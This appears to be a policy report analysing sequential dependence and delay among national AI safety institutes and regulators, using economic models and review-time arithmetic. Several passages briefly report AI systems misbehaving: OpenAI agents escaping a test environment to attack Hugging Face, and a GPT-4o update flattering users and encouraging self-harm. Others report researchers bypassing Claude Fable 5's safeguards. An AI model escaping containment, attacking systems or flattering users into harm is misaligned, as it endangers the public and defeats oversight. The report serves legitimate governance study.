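# Do National AI Safety Bodies Wait for Foreign Regulators? Sequential Dependence and Delay

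## What does it mean for one AI safety body to depend on another?

Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked the American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The institute tests advanced AI models for the British government but has no legal power to demand access to them. If the companies complied, it could therefore begin its tests only after the American ones.

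In this report, a "national AI safety body" is either an AI safety institute or an AI regulator. The term also includes the European Union's AI Office, although it serves a bloc rather than a single country. An AI safety institute tests and studies the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, usually without power to compel the companies that build them. An AI regulator has legal power to demand information, order changes, restrict a product or impose fines. Britain set up its institute in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries with similar organisations, including France and Japan.

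Most national AI safety bodies monitor companies that are governed by another country's law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reports that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models, beyond Britain's legal reach. A developer's home jurisdiction is the country whose law governs it directly, and for most frontier models that is the United States.

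Sequential dependence exists when a body decides, or can decide, only after another country's body has acted. The lead regulator is the body whose decision others wait for, usually the authority of the largest market or of the country that makes the product. A follower is a body that acts after the lead regulator, whether by choice, because a rule requires it, or because it lacks information. These labels describe the order of events, not competence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación, puts the American testing centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, yet the British institute was the follower in September. A lead regulator also doesn't have to be a regulator in the legal sense. The September request reportedly came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

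An agreed fix is a safety measure that the bodies concerned already accept is needed but have not all put into force. Without that restriction, we could not measure delay, because some countries would still be deciding whether to adopt the measure, which takes time for good reasons.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of frontier AI rules and commitments, including six US state bills and the EU's code of practice. All nine ask developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them, so a published safety framework is close to being an agreed solution. But the rules differ on what counts as a catastrophe. The current American bills set high thresholds of deaths or economic damage, while the EU also counts rights violations and environmental harm.

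### Three forms of dependence

A body with the power to act on a particular model may hold its decision until a lead regulator has judged that model. This appeals to small authorities with few testers. The wait lasts as long as the lead regulator's review plus the time the follower needs to make its own decision. The follower also relies on the lead regulator to share its findings, which it might not do. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in La Nación, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. A foreign regulator that had planned to read American safety reports before deciding would have been left without them.

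Waiting for another body's rules is different because no particular model is at issue. A government delays or softens its own law to avoid being stricter than the lead regulator, as some suspect Britain of doing with its long-promised AI bill. The wait could be indefinite, since the larger country may never legislate and may prefer that others do not. The American testing centre is part of NIST, the US standards agency. Its mandate, published on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, includes representing US interests abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A foreign institute that deals with the centre therefore has a testing partner that is also instructed to argue against strict foreign rules.

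The September request belongs to a third form, in which a body cannot act because another country's authorities control the information or access it needs. Nobody in London could have ended the wait by changing their mind. The British institute always relies on developers' goodwill, and a developer may refuse for its own commercial reasons, but this dependence on a company becomes sequential dependence between countries only when a government tells the company whom to serve first.

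The European Commission has an information problem that does not involve this kind of dependence. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that Brussels had learned of some AI incidents from the press and that companies themselves sometimes did not know what their AI agents were doing. The Commission lacked full information, but on her account no foreign authority was withholding it.

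These forms of dependence can also combine. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework for early access to models. Under it, developers may give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. A foreign institute among those partners could start up to a month late because it lacked access. If its government then chose to wait for the American findings before making any decision, that would add a second delay.

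### Who can compel a developer, and who has to ask

A body's legal powers largely determine which of these forms of dependence it is exposed to. The table shows the legal position of the British, American and European bodies in early December 2026, and the original mandates of the other five institutes.

| Body | Legal powers over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Voluntary |
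| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | None | Voluntary, under agreements |
| EU AI Office | Over general-purpose models: information requests, evaluations, corrective measures, market restrictions, fines | Compulsory |
| National authorities under the EU AI Act | Over prohibited practices now; over high-risk systems from December 2027 | Compulsory for systems in their remit; the AI Office handles general-purpose models |
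| Japan AI Safety Institute | None | Voluntary |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act | Voluntary |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | None | Voluntary |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | None | Voluntary |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | None | Voluntary |

The EU AI Office is the outlier because, on paper, it needs no permission from the US government to examine an American model. The office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models (those with many different uses, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude). Developers of these models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2025. According to the Commission's guidance, for the first year the office could receive information from developers and hold technical talks with them, but could not enforce those duties. Since 2 August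 2026 it can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to correct or reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). These powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters and include restricting a model's access to the EU market, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports.

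Sources disagree about how early the office can compel access to a model. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, argues that the Act covers models from the pre-training phase if their developer plans to sell them in the EU. Specialists cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* point instead to the Act's general exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market, and doubt that the Act covers accidents during internal tests. A Commission official answered that it can apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. For now, the office can clearly compel access to models on sale, but its power over models still in the laboratory, where the voluntary institutes do much of their work, is open to challenge. An institute can also gain access without legal powers. Farrell's example is the British institute, which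 has none but published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement.

The AI Office enforces some parts of the Act, and authorities in each member state enforce others. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Office and these authorities have shared enforcement of a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

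The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stated in November that Britain's institute "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor disclosure of incidents.

The American centre has had three names in about three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and took its present name after a September 2026 order told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". It still relies on voluntary cooperation. By June, according to CSIS, it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release. The June executive order expressly rules out using its framework for mandatory licensing or preclearance. A bill that two members of Congress introduced on 10 November would make reviews compulsory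 but assign them to the National Security Agency, MeriTalk reports.

Outsiders also find it hard to see how the American process works. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A foreign body waiting for the American process could not have known what terms applied.

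Japan opened its institute in February 2024 and Singapore named one that May. Canada and South Korea launched theirs in November 2024, and Australia announced its own in November 2025. All five started as research, testing and advisory bodies. Unlike the others, South Korea has a general AI law, in force since January 2026, but the science ministry holds the powers under it.

### How to tell waiting from its look-alikes

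That one country acted after another proves little, because several ordinary causes produce the same sequence.

A lack of staff or preparation is the most common cause of delays that can be mistaken for waiting on a foreign regulator. In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises the reasons given in the law's recitals: technical standards were late, and member states were late in setting up their authorities. Someone who knew only that the US was hostile to AI regulation at the time might have thought Brussels was waiting for Washington. Slow enforcement by the AI Office could also be mistaken for waiting if it were caused by a lack of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*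 cites a study in which Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Domestic politics can stall a measure with no foreign body involved. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, originally required developers to hire outside evaluators, but the legislature dropped the requirement from the final text after fierce opposition. California removed a similar clause from its own law before it was signed. The two changes came within months of each other, and CSIS attributes them to domestic resistance and a lack of agreement.

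A government may also decline to copy the EU's wide list of risks because it thinks the list is too wide. In that case, the country is not late in adopting the measure, because governments never agreed that it was the right fix.

Finally, a shared trigger can look like dependence. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 6 November the AI Office put specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about this and similar incidents, and Virkkunen remarked that several US states were investigating too, according to ECO. Whichever authority moved first, all of them were responding to the same events. Legal calendars have a similar effect. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That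 was about six weeks after the attack but only three weeks after the office's enforcement powers began, and the start date of those powers explains the timing better than any foreign decision could.

A claim that one safety body waited for another is convincing only if it meets three conditions. Someone in a position to know must have cited the other country's action as the reason for holding back, the follower must have decided soon after the leader, and no other explanation can fit the facts better.

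The strongest evidence of dependence is an official statement that one body is waiting for another, though ministers sometimes cite international alignment to hide a domestic dispute. Timing alone is weak evidence, but it becomes much stronger when the leader's date moves unexpectedly and the follower's date moves with it, because domestic causes of delay, such as staffing problems, are unlikely to coincide with a foreign postponement. Timing can also be evidence against dependence, as when the supposed follower acts first or does nothing for years after the leader has acted.

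*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Brussels was eyeing a global AI deal after the US midterm elections. On this test, that timing at most suggests dependence, because Brussels may simply have picked a moment when the US could bargain, without holding back any rule of its own.

Where the problem is access, the test needs adjusting, because the follower has made no choice to explain. The evidence has to show that the body wanted the model or the information, that it did not get it, and that a foreign government's action was the cause. For the September request, there is good evidence of the cause. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a senior American official gave Politico the reason, saying the policy applied to every new frontier model, and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.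 How much the institute lost is less certain. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, and on 12 October the AI minister said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports.

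## Why would a regulator wait for another country to act first?

A regulator that waits gives up months of protection. In return, it may hope for the other country's evidence, less blame if its decision goes wrong, or a rule that companies cannot avoid by moving elsewhere. These motives justify waits of different lengths, and the wait for evidence is the easiest to quantify.

### When a wait pays for itself

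Suppose a regulator is considering whether to order developers to cut their AI agents off from the open internet during tests. It believes with probability p that this is the right fix. If the fix is wrong, adopting it causes a loss L, for example because developers abandon research needlessly. If the fix is right, every month without it causes harm h. A larger foreign regulator is studying the same measure and will reveal after T months whether the fix is right.

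Acting today carries an expected loss of (1 − p)L, because the regulator loses L only if the fix is wrong. Waiting carries an expected loss of p·h·T, because the harm accrues only if the fix is right. Waiting therefore pays when

(1 − p)L > p·h·T

If p = 0.8, L = £10 million and h = £1 million, acting today has an expected loss of £2 million, and waiting has an expected loss of £0.8 million a month. The two losses are equal at 2.5 months, so it is worth waiting for a leader that will report in two months, but not for one that needs three.

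This assumes that the leader's finding is correct and holds in the follower's country too, that its date is known, and that nobody can recover L once the order is in force. It also assumes that the fix is still worth adopting after the wait. If developers will withdraw the dangerous model in two months anyway, a regulator that waits three will learn the truth about a measure it no longer needs. The limit moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

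| Change to the example | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 months |
| The regulator is only 50% sure of the fix | 10 months |
| The regulator is 95% sure of the fix | About 16 days |
| The regulator can undo a mistake cheaply, so L is 4 | 1 month |
| Acting alone requires a review that costs 2 | 5 months |
| The leader is wrong one time in ten, and the harm would last a year | About 5 weeks |

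The 95% row matters most for an agreed fix, where p is high and a regulator has little left to learn from abroad. A regulator that accepts the fix and still waits a year must have a reason other than learning. Some doubt about the details can remain, as it does with safety frameworks.

A regulator has good reason to wait when p is low or a mistake is hard to undo. If it imposes the wrong fix, it may drive out useful work and have to start again. Waiting also saves experts' time, which is why the limit doubles in the row with the costly review. Few people can test a frontier model well, and a small institute that relies on a competent foreign assessment can assign its testers to something nobody has examined. Ten institutes that run the same test on the same model may well learn less than if they divided the work.

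### Why the wait may never end

Foreign regulators seldom commit to a decision date. Suppose instead that the leader has a 50% chance of deciding each month. The wait then lasts one month half the time, two months a quarter of the time, and so on, for an average of two months. That is below the 2.5-month limit, so the follower waits.

If a month passes with no decision, the leader still has a 50% chance of deciding each month, so the expected remaining wait is still two months and the calculation still favours waiting over acting alone. This holds however long the follower has already waited. After six months, the expected harm from the delay has reached 4.8, more than twice the loss of 2 that the follower was trying to avoid.

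If the 50% estimate is right, this rarely matters, because only one wait in 64 lasts longer than six months. The danger is that the estimate is wrong and the leader has quietly dropped the subject. A follower can protect itself by treating silence as evidence that the leader will never decide. Suppose it initially puts the chance of that at 10%. Its estimate should rise to 18% after one silent month and 31% after two. Another month of waiting adds 0.8 in expected harm and saves 2 if the leader reports, so waiting is worthwhile only while the chance of a report that month is above 40%. After two silent months that chance has fallen to 35%, so the follower should act.

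### When both regulators wait

If two regulators each expect the other to act first, both will wait, and each may assume the other has not decided because its review is slow.

*Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994), as summarised in lecture notes from Ohio State University, studies why firms might delay investing in a recession. Some firms find an investment that is risky but profitable on average. Each would be more confident in it after seeing others invest, so each would rather let the others go first. If they all wait, nobody learns anything and the recession continues.

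In this model, when watching others is valuable enough that firms are tempted to wait, each firm invests with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting. On average, firms earn exactly what they would if they couldn't observe each other, because the losses from delay cancel the whole gain from learning. With a very large number of firms, there is almost no investment for a while, and then it either surges or collapses, sometimes collapsing even when the investment was good. Patient firms almost never make a bad investment, but they do miss good ones. For a regulator, the equivalent would be never adopting a good safety measure.

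The numbers from the earlier example give a similar result for two regulators if a month's experience with the fix in either country reveals the truth to both. Each regulator is indifferent between acting and waiting when the other has a 40% chance of acting each month. If both act at that rate, each expects to lose 2, the same as from acting at once and learning nothing. If they agree that one goes first, the leader still expects to lose 2, but the follower expects to lose only 0.8. The leader has no reason to back out if it is convinced that the other will wait, because delay would then bring it harm and no information.

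A recognised lead regulator can be better than none, even though the other country then depends on it. Differences between countries may determine which one leads. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, point out that everyone would like to wait for someone else to decide, but the best-informed party loses least by deciding early.

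### When later decisions add no new information

Once a leader has acted, the others must judge how much evidence its decision provides. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, shows how this can go wrong using a hundred diners who choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each also has a private hint, all equally reliable, and 99 of the hints favour B. The one diner whose hint favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second diner's hint favours B, but it cancels out the first diner's, so she falls back on the 51% and also goes to A. She would have chosen A whatever her hint was, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position. All hundred end up in A, although their combined hints make it practically certain that B is better.

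Regulators can fall into the same trap if they see one another's decisions but not the evidence behind them. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' simplest model, two early adoptions are enough to make the third party adopt even when its own evidence points the other way. They call this an informational cascade, in which each party does best to copy the last one whatever its own evidence. Cascades form quickly even when private evidence is barely better than a coin toss, and the chance that none has begun after ten decisions is below 0.1%. If each party's evidence is right 75% of the time, a long line of parties still settles on the wrong choice about 19% of the time.

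A later decision adds information only if the regulator's own evidence could have changed it. If ten countries approve a model and eight would have approved it whatever their tests found, only two of the approvals add information about the model. Those eight countries may still have saved money and avoided delay, but nobody should cite their approvals as independent confirmation.

The order matters too. If the best-informed party goes first, the second copies it and everything afterwards rests on one party's evidence. In the model, later parties would be better off if the leader were slightly less well informed than they are, because the second would then rely on its own evidence and reveal it by its choice. A well-informed party late in the line can also break a mistaken cascade. By this reasoning, the American centre can test before the better-funded British institute without much harm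 to the quality of decisions, provided that the British still run their own tests and act on what they find. (A budget is only a rough guide to accuracy.)

Publishing evidence helps more than publishing conclusions alone. If later parties can see all the earlier evidence, contrary findings accumulate and eventually overturn a mistake. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that in a sequence of 1,000 decisions, with evidence that is 75% accurate, just ten public releases of evidence raise the chance of ending on the right choice from 81% to 98%. The American centre's decision to stop publishing its research therefore harms foreign bodies that follow its lead. Banerjee also suggests keeping the first few decision-makers from seeing one another's choices. For safety institutes, this would mean running several separate tests before anyone announces a result.

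Neither of these models explains delay by itself, because the parties decide in a fixed order, and Banerjee explicitly rules out postponement. The models can, however, explain a long period in which each party copies the refusals of those before it. Iowa farmers took nine years on average to adopt hybrid corn after first hearing of it, and Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that they were copying their neighbours' reluctance until better evidence arrived. This is plausible, but the record could look the same if the farmers had ignored their neighbours and slowly made up their own minds.

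### Letting another country run the experiment

A regulator may also wait because trying out a policy is expensive and anyone can learn from the results for free. A state in a federation likewise has less reason to test a policy itself if it can see its neighbour's results. This works against the usual hope that states will serve as "laboratories" for new policies, an idea that *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) traces to the American judge Louis Brandeis.

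*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models two governments, which may be states in a federation or independent countries. Each decides whether to pay for an experiment, sees both results, and then keeps its own policy or adopts the other's. Suppose an experiment costs 0.3, succeeds half the time, and is worth 1 when it succeeds. A country on its own would run it, since the expected benefit is 0.5. If an identical neighbour is already running one, a second experiment helps the country only when its own succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected benefit is then 0.25, which is less than the cost, so the country waits and copies. But both countries could adopt a successful policy, so the second experiment would be worth 0.5 to them together, and they are worse off without it.

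The temptation to wait is strongest between countries that want similar things, because each can use the other's policy with little adjustment. When their goals differ very little, only one country experiments. When their goals differ somewhat more, Callander and Harstad find that both experiment, but each deliberately chooses a policy that is less useful to the other, so that the other has to run its own experiment. Waiting should therefore be most common among close allies with similar laws. The argument applies better to new kinds of tests or rules than to an agreed fix, because most of the experimenting behind an agreed fix is already done.

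Free riding is hard to confirm from records of which governments adopted which policies. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares governments that learn from one another with governments that learn only from their own experience. The two produce such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence of policies spreading between governments could come from governments acting independently. According to Wikisum's *Volden, Ting, and Carpenter*, unsigned student notes on the paper, the model predicts that fewer governments experiment when they can learn from others.

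Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, finds that countries' climate efforts rise together over time, even though free riding ought to be easy to find in climate policy, where every country benefits when another cuts its emissions. His explanation is that one country's action shows others that a green transition can work and pay. The correlation counts against the simple prediction that more effort in one country means less in others, but it doesn't prove that countries learn from one another, since shared causes such as cheaper technology could also produce it.

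### Fear of acting alone

A government that is sure a fix is right may still wait because it fears losing investment. If it regulates alone, a developer may build its next data centre elsewhere or leave the country out of a product launch. This fear is more reasonable for a small market than for a large one. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) lists the size of the EU market among the reasons companies would comply with its AI rules rather than leave. Once a large market has adopted the same rule, a developer gains much less by avoiding the small one.

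Such a government is waiting for the leader to adopt the rule, so proof that the fix works would not be enough to make it act. Outsiders can use this to distinguish it from a government that is waiting for evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that a small amount of new public information can break a cascade, whereas conformity based on penalties or on the benefits of doing as others do grows stronger as more people join. A regulator that still doesn't act after strong new evidence appears probably wasn't waiting for evidence.

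Blame affects officials rather than their countries. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, list both risk aversion and free riding among the recognised obstacles to experiments by American states. The economists Scharfstein and Stein offered one explanation in 1990. In their model, managers imitate earlier managers, even when this leads to a worse decision, because they are rewarded for convincing a superior that they are right. Banerjee contrasts this explanation with his own.

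The same could be true of an official whose minister cannot judge a technical decision directly. People may blame her for a bad order that no other country issued, but hardly at all for harm that occurred while she waited for Washington or Brussels. If she counts only a quarter of that harm, although the public bears all of it, the longest wait she would accept in the original example rises from 2.5 months to 10.

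### What the first mover gains

One reason a large regulator may not wait is the chance to shape other countries' rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described how EU rules spread beyond Europe, which she called the Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung applied her account to AI and distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies sell the EU-compliant version of a product elsewhere, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws.

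Whether companies apply EU rules outside the EU (the de facto effect) depends on their costs. They are more likely to do so when the EU market is too large to abandon, the EU's rules are stricter than others, its regulators are capable, and customers will keep buying a product that becomes more expensive or less useful. The effect also requires that separate versions be expensive to maintain, for instance because compliance changes a system early in its development. Another government may adopt similar rules (the de jure effect) because it thinks the EU's text is good, encounters it in international negotiations, or accepts it as part of a trade arrangement. It may also find that its own companies already comply, so a similar law would add little cost.

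In August 2022, when the EU's AI law was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that both effects were likely for parts of it, and more likely than equivalent effects from American or Chinese rules. They were most confident about some of the high-risk systems. The EU has since postponed the duties for those systems, so companies have not yet had to make the choice that much of the forecast depends on.

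Regulators may compete to act first if they hope to influence the rules other countries adopt. Callander and Harstad find that governments may experiment more when they expect a central authority to impose one policy on all of them later, because each wants its own policy to be chosen. No such authority exists for AI, but the prospect of an international standard could have a similar effect. A small country has much less chance of seeing its policy become that standard, since few companies would redesign a global product to suit a small market.

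The Brussels effect makes waiting safer for followers but can reduce their influence over the safety measures that companies adopt. If developers apply an EU safety measure worldwide and it removes half the harm in a country that has no such rule, h falls to 0.5 and the longest worthwhile wait rises to five months. But the measure was designed for European conditions, and a government that stayed out of the drafting may find that companies have already built their products around it. For this reason, Siegmann and Anderljung expected governments outside the EU to want a larger part in its rule-making.

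## How much delay does a chain of regulators add?

When each regulator waits for the previous country's decision, the delays add up, so the last country can go unprotected for far longer than any single regulator took to decide.

Suppose researchers find a prompt that gets an AI model to write working attack code, and five countries already agree that companies offering the model must install a filter against it. In each country, the national body would hear of the discovery after half a month (notice). It would then spend two months checking that the filter works and doesn't block too much legitimate use (review), and half a month issuing an order (decision). Companies would have one more month to install the filter (compliance). A country that acts without waiting for the others would therefore have the filter in force four months after the discovery.

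If all five countries hear of the problem at the same time and none waits for another, all are protected after four months. If each country starts its review only once the filter is in force in the country before it, the fifth is protected after 18 months. This falls to 14 months if each starts when the previous one announces its decision, because one country's compliance period then overlaps with the next one's review. It falls to 12 months if each starts when the previous one publishes its test results. Prompt publication can therefore protect the last country six months sooner without any regulator working faster.

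### Five reviews in a row, behind a leader, or together

Real reviews vary in length, and the variation changes the comparison. From here on, only review time counts. The five bodies' review times are independent and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two months. As with the foreign leader in the previous section, the chance of a decision in the coming week stays the same however long a review has run. Half of all reviews finish within about six weeks, but one in twenty lasts more than six months.

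If the bodies go one after another, the average times simply add up:

2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10 months

If all five start on the same day, the fix is in place everywhere when the slowest finishes. With five reviews running, the first ends after 2/5 of a month on average. Four are left, and because the time already spent makes no difference, the next ends after a further 2/4 of a month. The remaining gaps are 2/3, 2/2 and 2/1:

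0.4 + 0.5 + 0.67 + 1 + 2 = 4.6 months

*Probable Approximate Coordination* (2023) uses the same steps to prove that the average wait for the slowest of n reviews is the mean time for one review multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. *The Random Walk of High Frequency Trading* (2014) gets the same formula by integration.

If four bodies wait for one leader and then start their own full reviews together, the total is the leader's two months plus the time for the slowest of four:

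2 + (0.5 + 0.67 + 1 + 2) = 6.2 months

A single leader adds much less delay than a full chain, and the difference grows with the number of countries. With ten bodies, the chain takes 20 months, the single-leader arrangement takes 7.7 and the simultaneous start takes 5.9.

The ten-month figure is the most reliable of the three, because average review times add up whatever the shape of the distribution and whether or not the reviews are independent. The 4.6-month figure for a simultaneous start is less reliable because it depends on both. If every review took exactly two months, a simultaneous start would take two months and the single-leader arrangement four. A simultaneous start would also average two months if one hard technical question held up all five bodies equally, because they would all finish together.

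A simultaneous start can also be slower than the model predicts. Five bodies reviewing the same AI model at once may all need the same few engineers at the developer, or the same scarce outside experts. If this doubled the average review time to four months, the simultaneous start would take 9.1 months and lose nearly all of its advantage over the chain.

### When following is faster

So far, each follower has repeated the leader's work in full and so gained nothing from waiting. If the followers instead read the leader's evidence and check that it applies at home, each might need only half a month on average. The slowest of the four checks would then take an average of 0.5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or 1.0 month. Adding the leader's 2 months gives a total of 3.0 months, which is less than the 4.6 months needed when all five bodies start at once and share nothing.

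The result reverses if the leader is slow. If the leader takes 12 months on average, the total is 13.0 months, although the four followers could have finished their own full reviews in 4.2 months.

Waiting for a leader brings the last of the four followers to a decision sooner only if the leader takes less than about 3.1 months, which is the difference between four independent reviews (4.2 months) and four short checks (1.0 month). If each check takes a month instead of half a month, the limit drops to 2.1 months. If followers repeat the whole review, waiting never saves time. A country deciding whether to follow therefore needs to estimate how long the leader will take and how much work the leader's assessment will save. The leader's size or prestige matters only if it affects one of these.

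The table gives three measures of delay: the date on which the last country acts, the total time the five countries spend without the fix, and the chance that at least one of them still lacks it after a year.

| Arrangement | Last country acts (average) | Total time without the fix | Chance of taking over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 10.0 months | 30 country-months | 29% |
| Four wait for one leader, then review in full | 6.2 months | 18 country-months | 5% |
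| All start at once | 4.6 months | 10 country-months | 1% |
| Four rely on a two-month leader | 3.0 months | 12 country-months | Under 1% |
| Four rely on a 12-month leader | 13.0 months | 62 country-months | 40% |

Starting simultaneously takes slightly less total time than relying on a fast leader. A follower that relies on the leader acts after 2.5 months on average, compared with 2 months if it works alone. But reliance avoids the long delays that occur when one of the five gets stuck on its own review for half a year.

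Which column matters depends on the harm. If the unfiltered model injures people in the country where it is used, the total is the better measure. At the earlier example's £1 million a month, the full chain costs £30 million, compared with £10 million for the simultaneous start. If an attacker can use the model from any country that lacks the filter, everyone remains exposed until the last country acts, and relying on a quick leader is better.

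A follower can also hedge by starting its own review on the first day and switching to the short check if the leader finishes first. On these numbers, it acts after 1.25 months on average with the two-month leader and 1.8 months with the 12-month one, both sooner than if it worked alone. However, it has to staff a review it may abandon, which a small institute may be unable to afford.

All these review times are invented, but measured ones exist for medicines, where regulators have followed one another for decades. The model also assumes that every regulator eventually approves. It leaves out the reasons for waiting, which can lead a regulator to wait even when waiting is slower.

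### Which AI fixes need action country by country

The chain matters only if each country has to act separately, and many AI fixes don't require that. Most of the leading American models are centrally served, meaning that they run on computers the developer or its cloud partners control and users reach them over the internet. The developer can change such a model once, and the change reaches every country.

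The fastest recent example began with an order from one government. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The US government then learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and a less restricted version called Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

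Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the remaining dates. The company trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The American testing centre tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, as Bove also reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

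Notice came at most a few days after the release, and compliance was almost immediate. The decision came before the review, and the model was unavailable for the 18 days the review lasted. No other country had to review or order anything, yet users everywhere got the new filter.

The fix also had drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding. It also maintains that weaker models on sale could find the same vulnerabilities, so the need for the fix was in dispute. A central change doesn't have to pass through a chain of regulators, but that also means no other country gets to decide whether the change is worth making.

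A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit it, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. If the developer releases the weights, it can do none of this to the copies people download.

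*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. Users can also easily turn off a safety filter supplied with such a model, and people have retrained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

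Some central action remains possible. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Developers can also publish a corrected version, but they cannot make anyone install it. Hospitals, banks and software firms may already run their own copies, often modified several times in different countries. Only an authority with power over these deployers can order them to update, so each country needs its own notice, review, decision and compliance. Even if every country started at the same time, the process would miss private copies held by people who ignore the law.

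Released weights make a national institute less dependent on others for access. It can download the model and test it without asking the developer or a foreign government, and an order like the one of 12 June cannot switch off the copies its country already uses. But release also makes any fix depend on action in every country.

Countries also have to impose legal duties separately, even when the model is centrally served. Only a country's own law can oblige a developer to keep a worldwide patch, report the next incident or compensate anyone. Developers also don't have to apply a fix worldwide. Switching a server-side filter on in one country and leaving it off in another may cost little, which weakens Siegmann and Anderljung's cost argument for why companies would sell one compliant version everywhere. A central fix therefore removes the chain only if the developer chooses to apply it everywhere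 or, as in June, has no practical way to separate its users.

### Delays measured in model generations

A ten-month delay matters more because the leading model changes often. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability and records which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

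If each model leads for seven weeks, the average two-month review lasts longer than a model's lead. The leading model changes about twice during the 3.0 months needed when bodies rely on a fast lead regulator, nearly three times during the 4.6 months needed when all bodies start at once, and about six times when five bodies act in turn. If each body approves a filter for one named model, the fifth may be approving it for a model that six others have overtaken.

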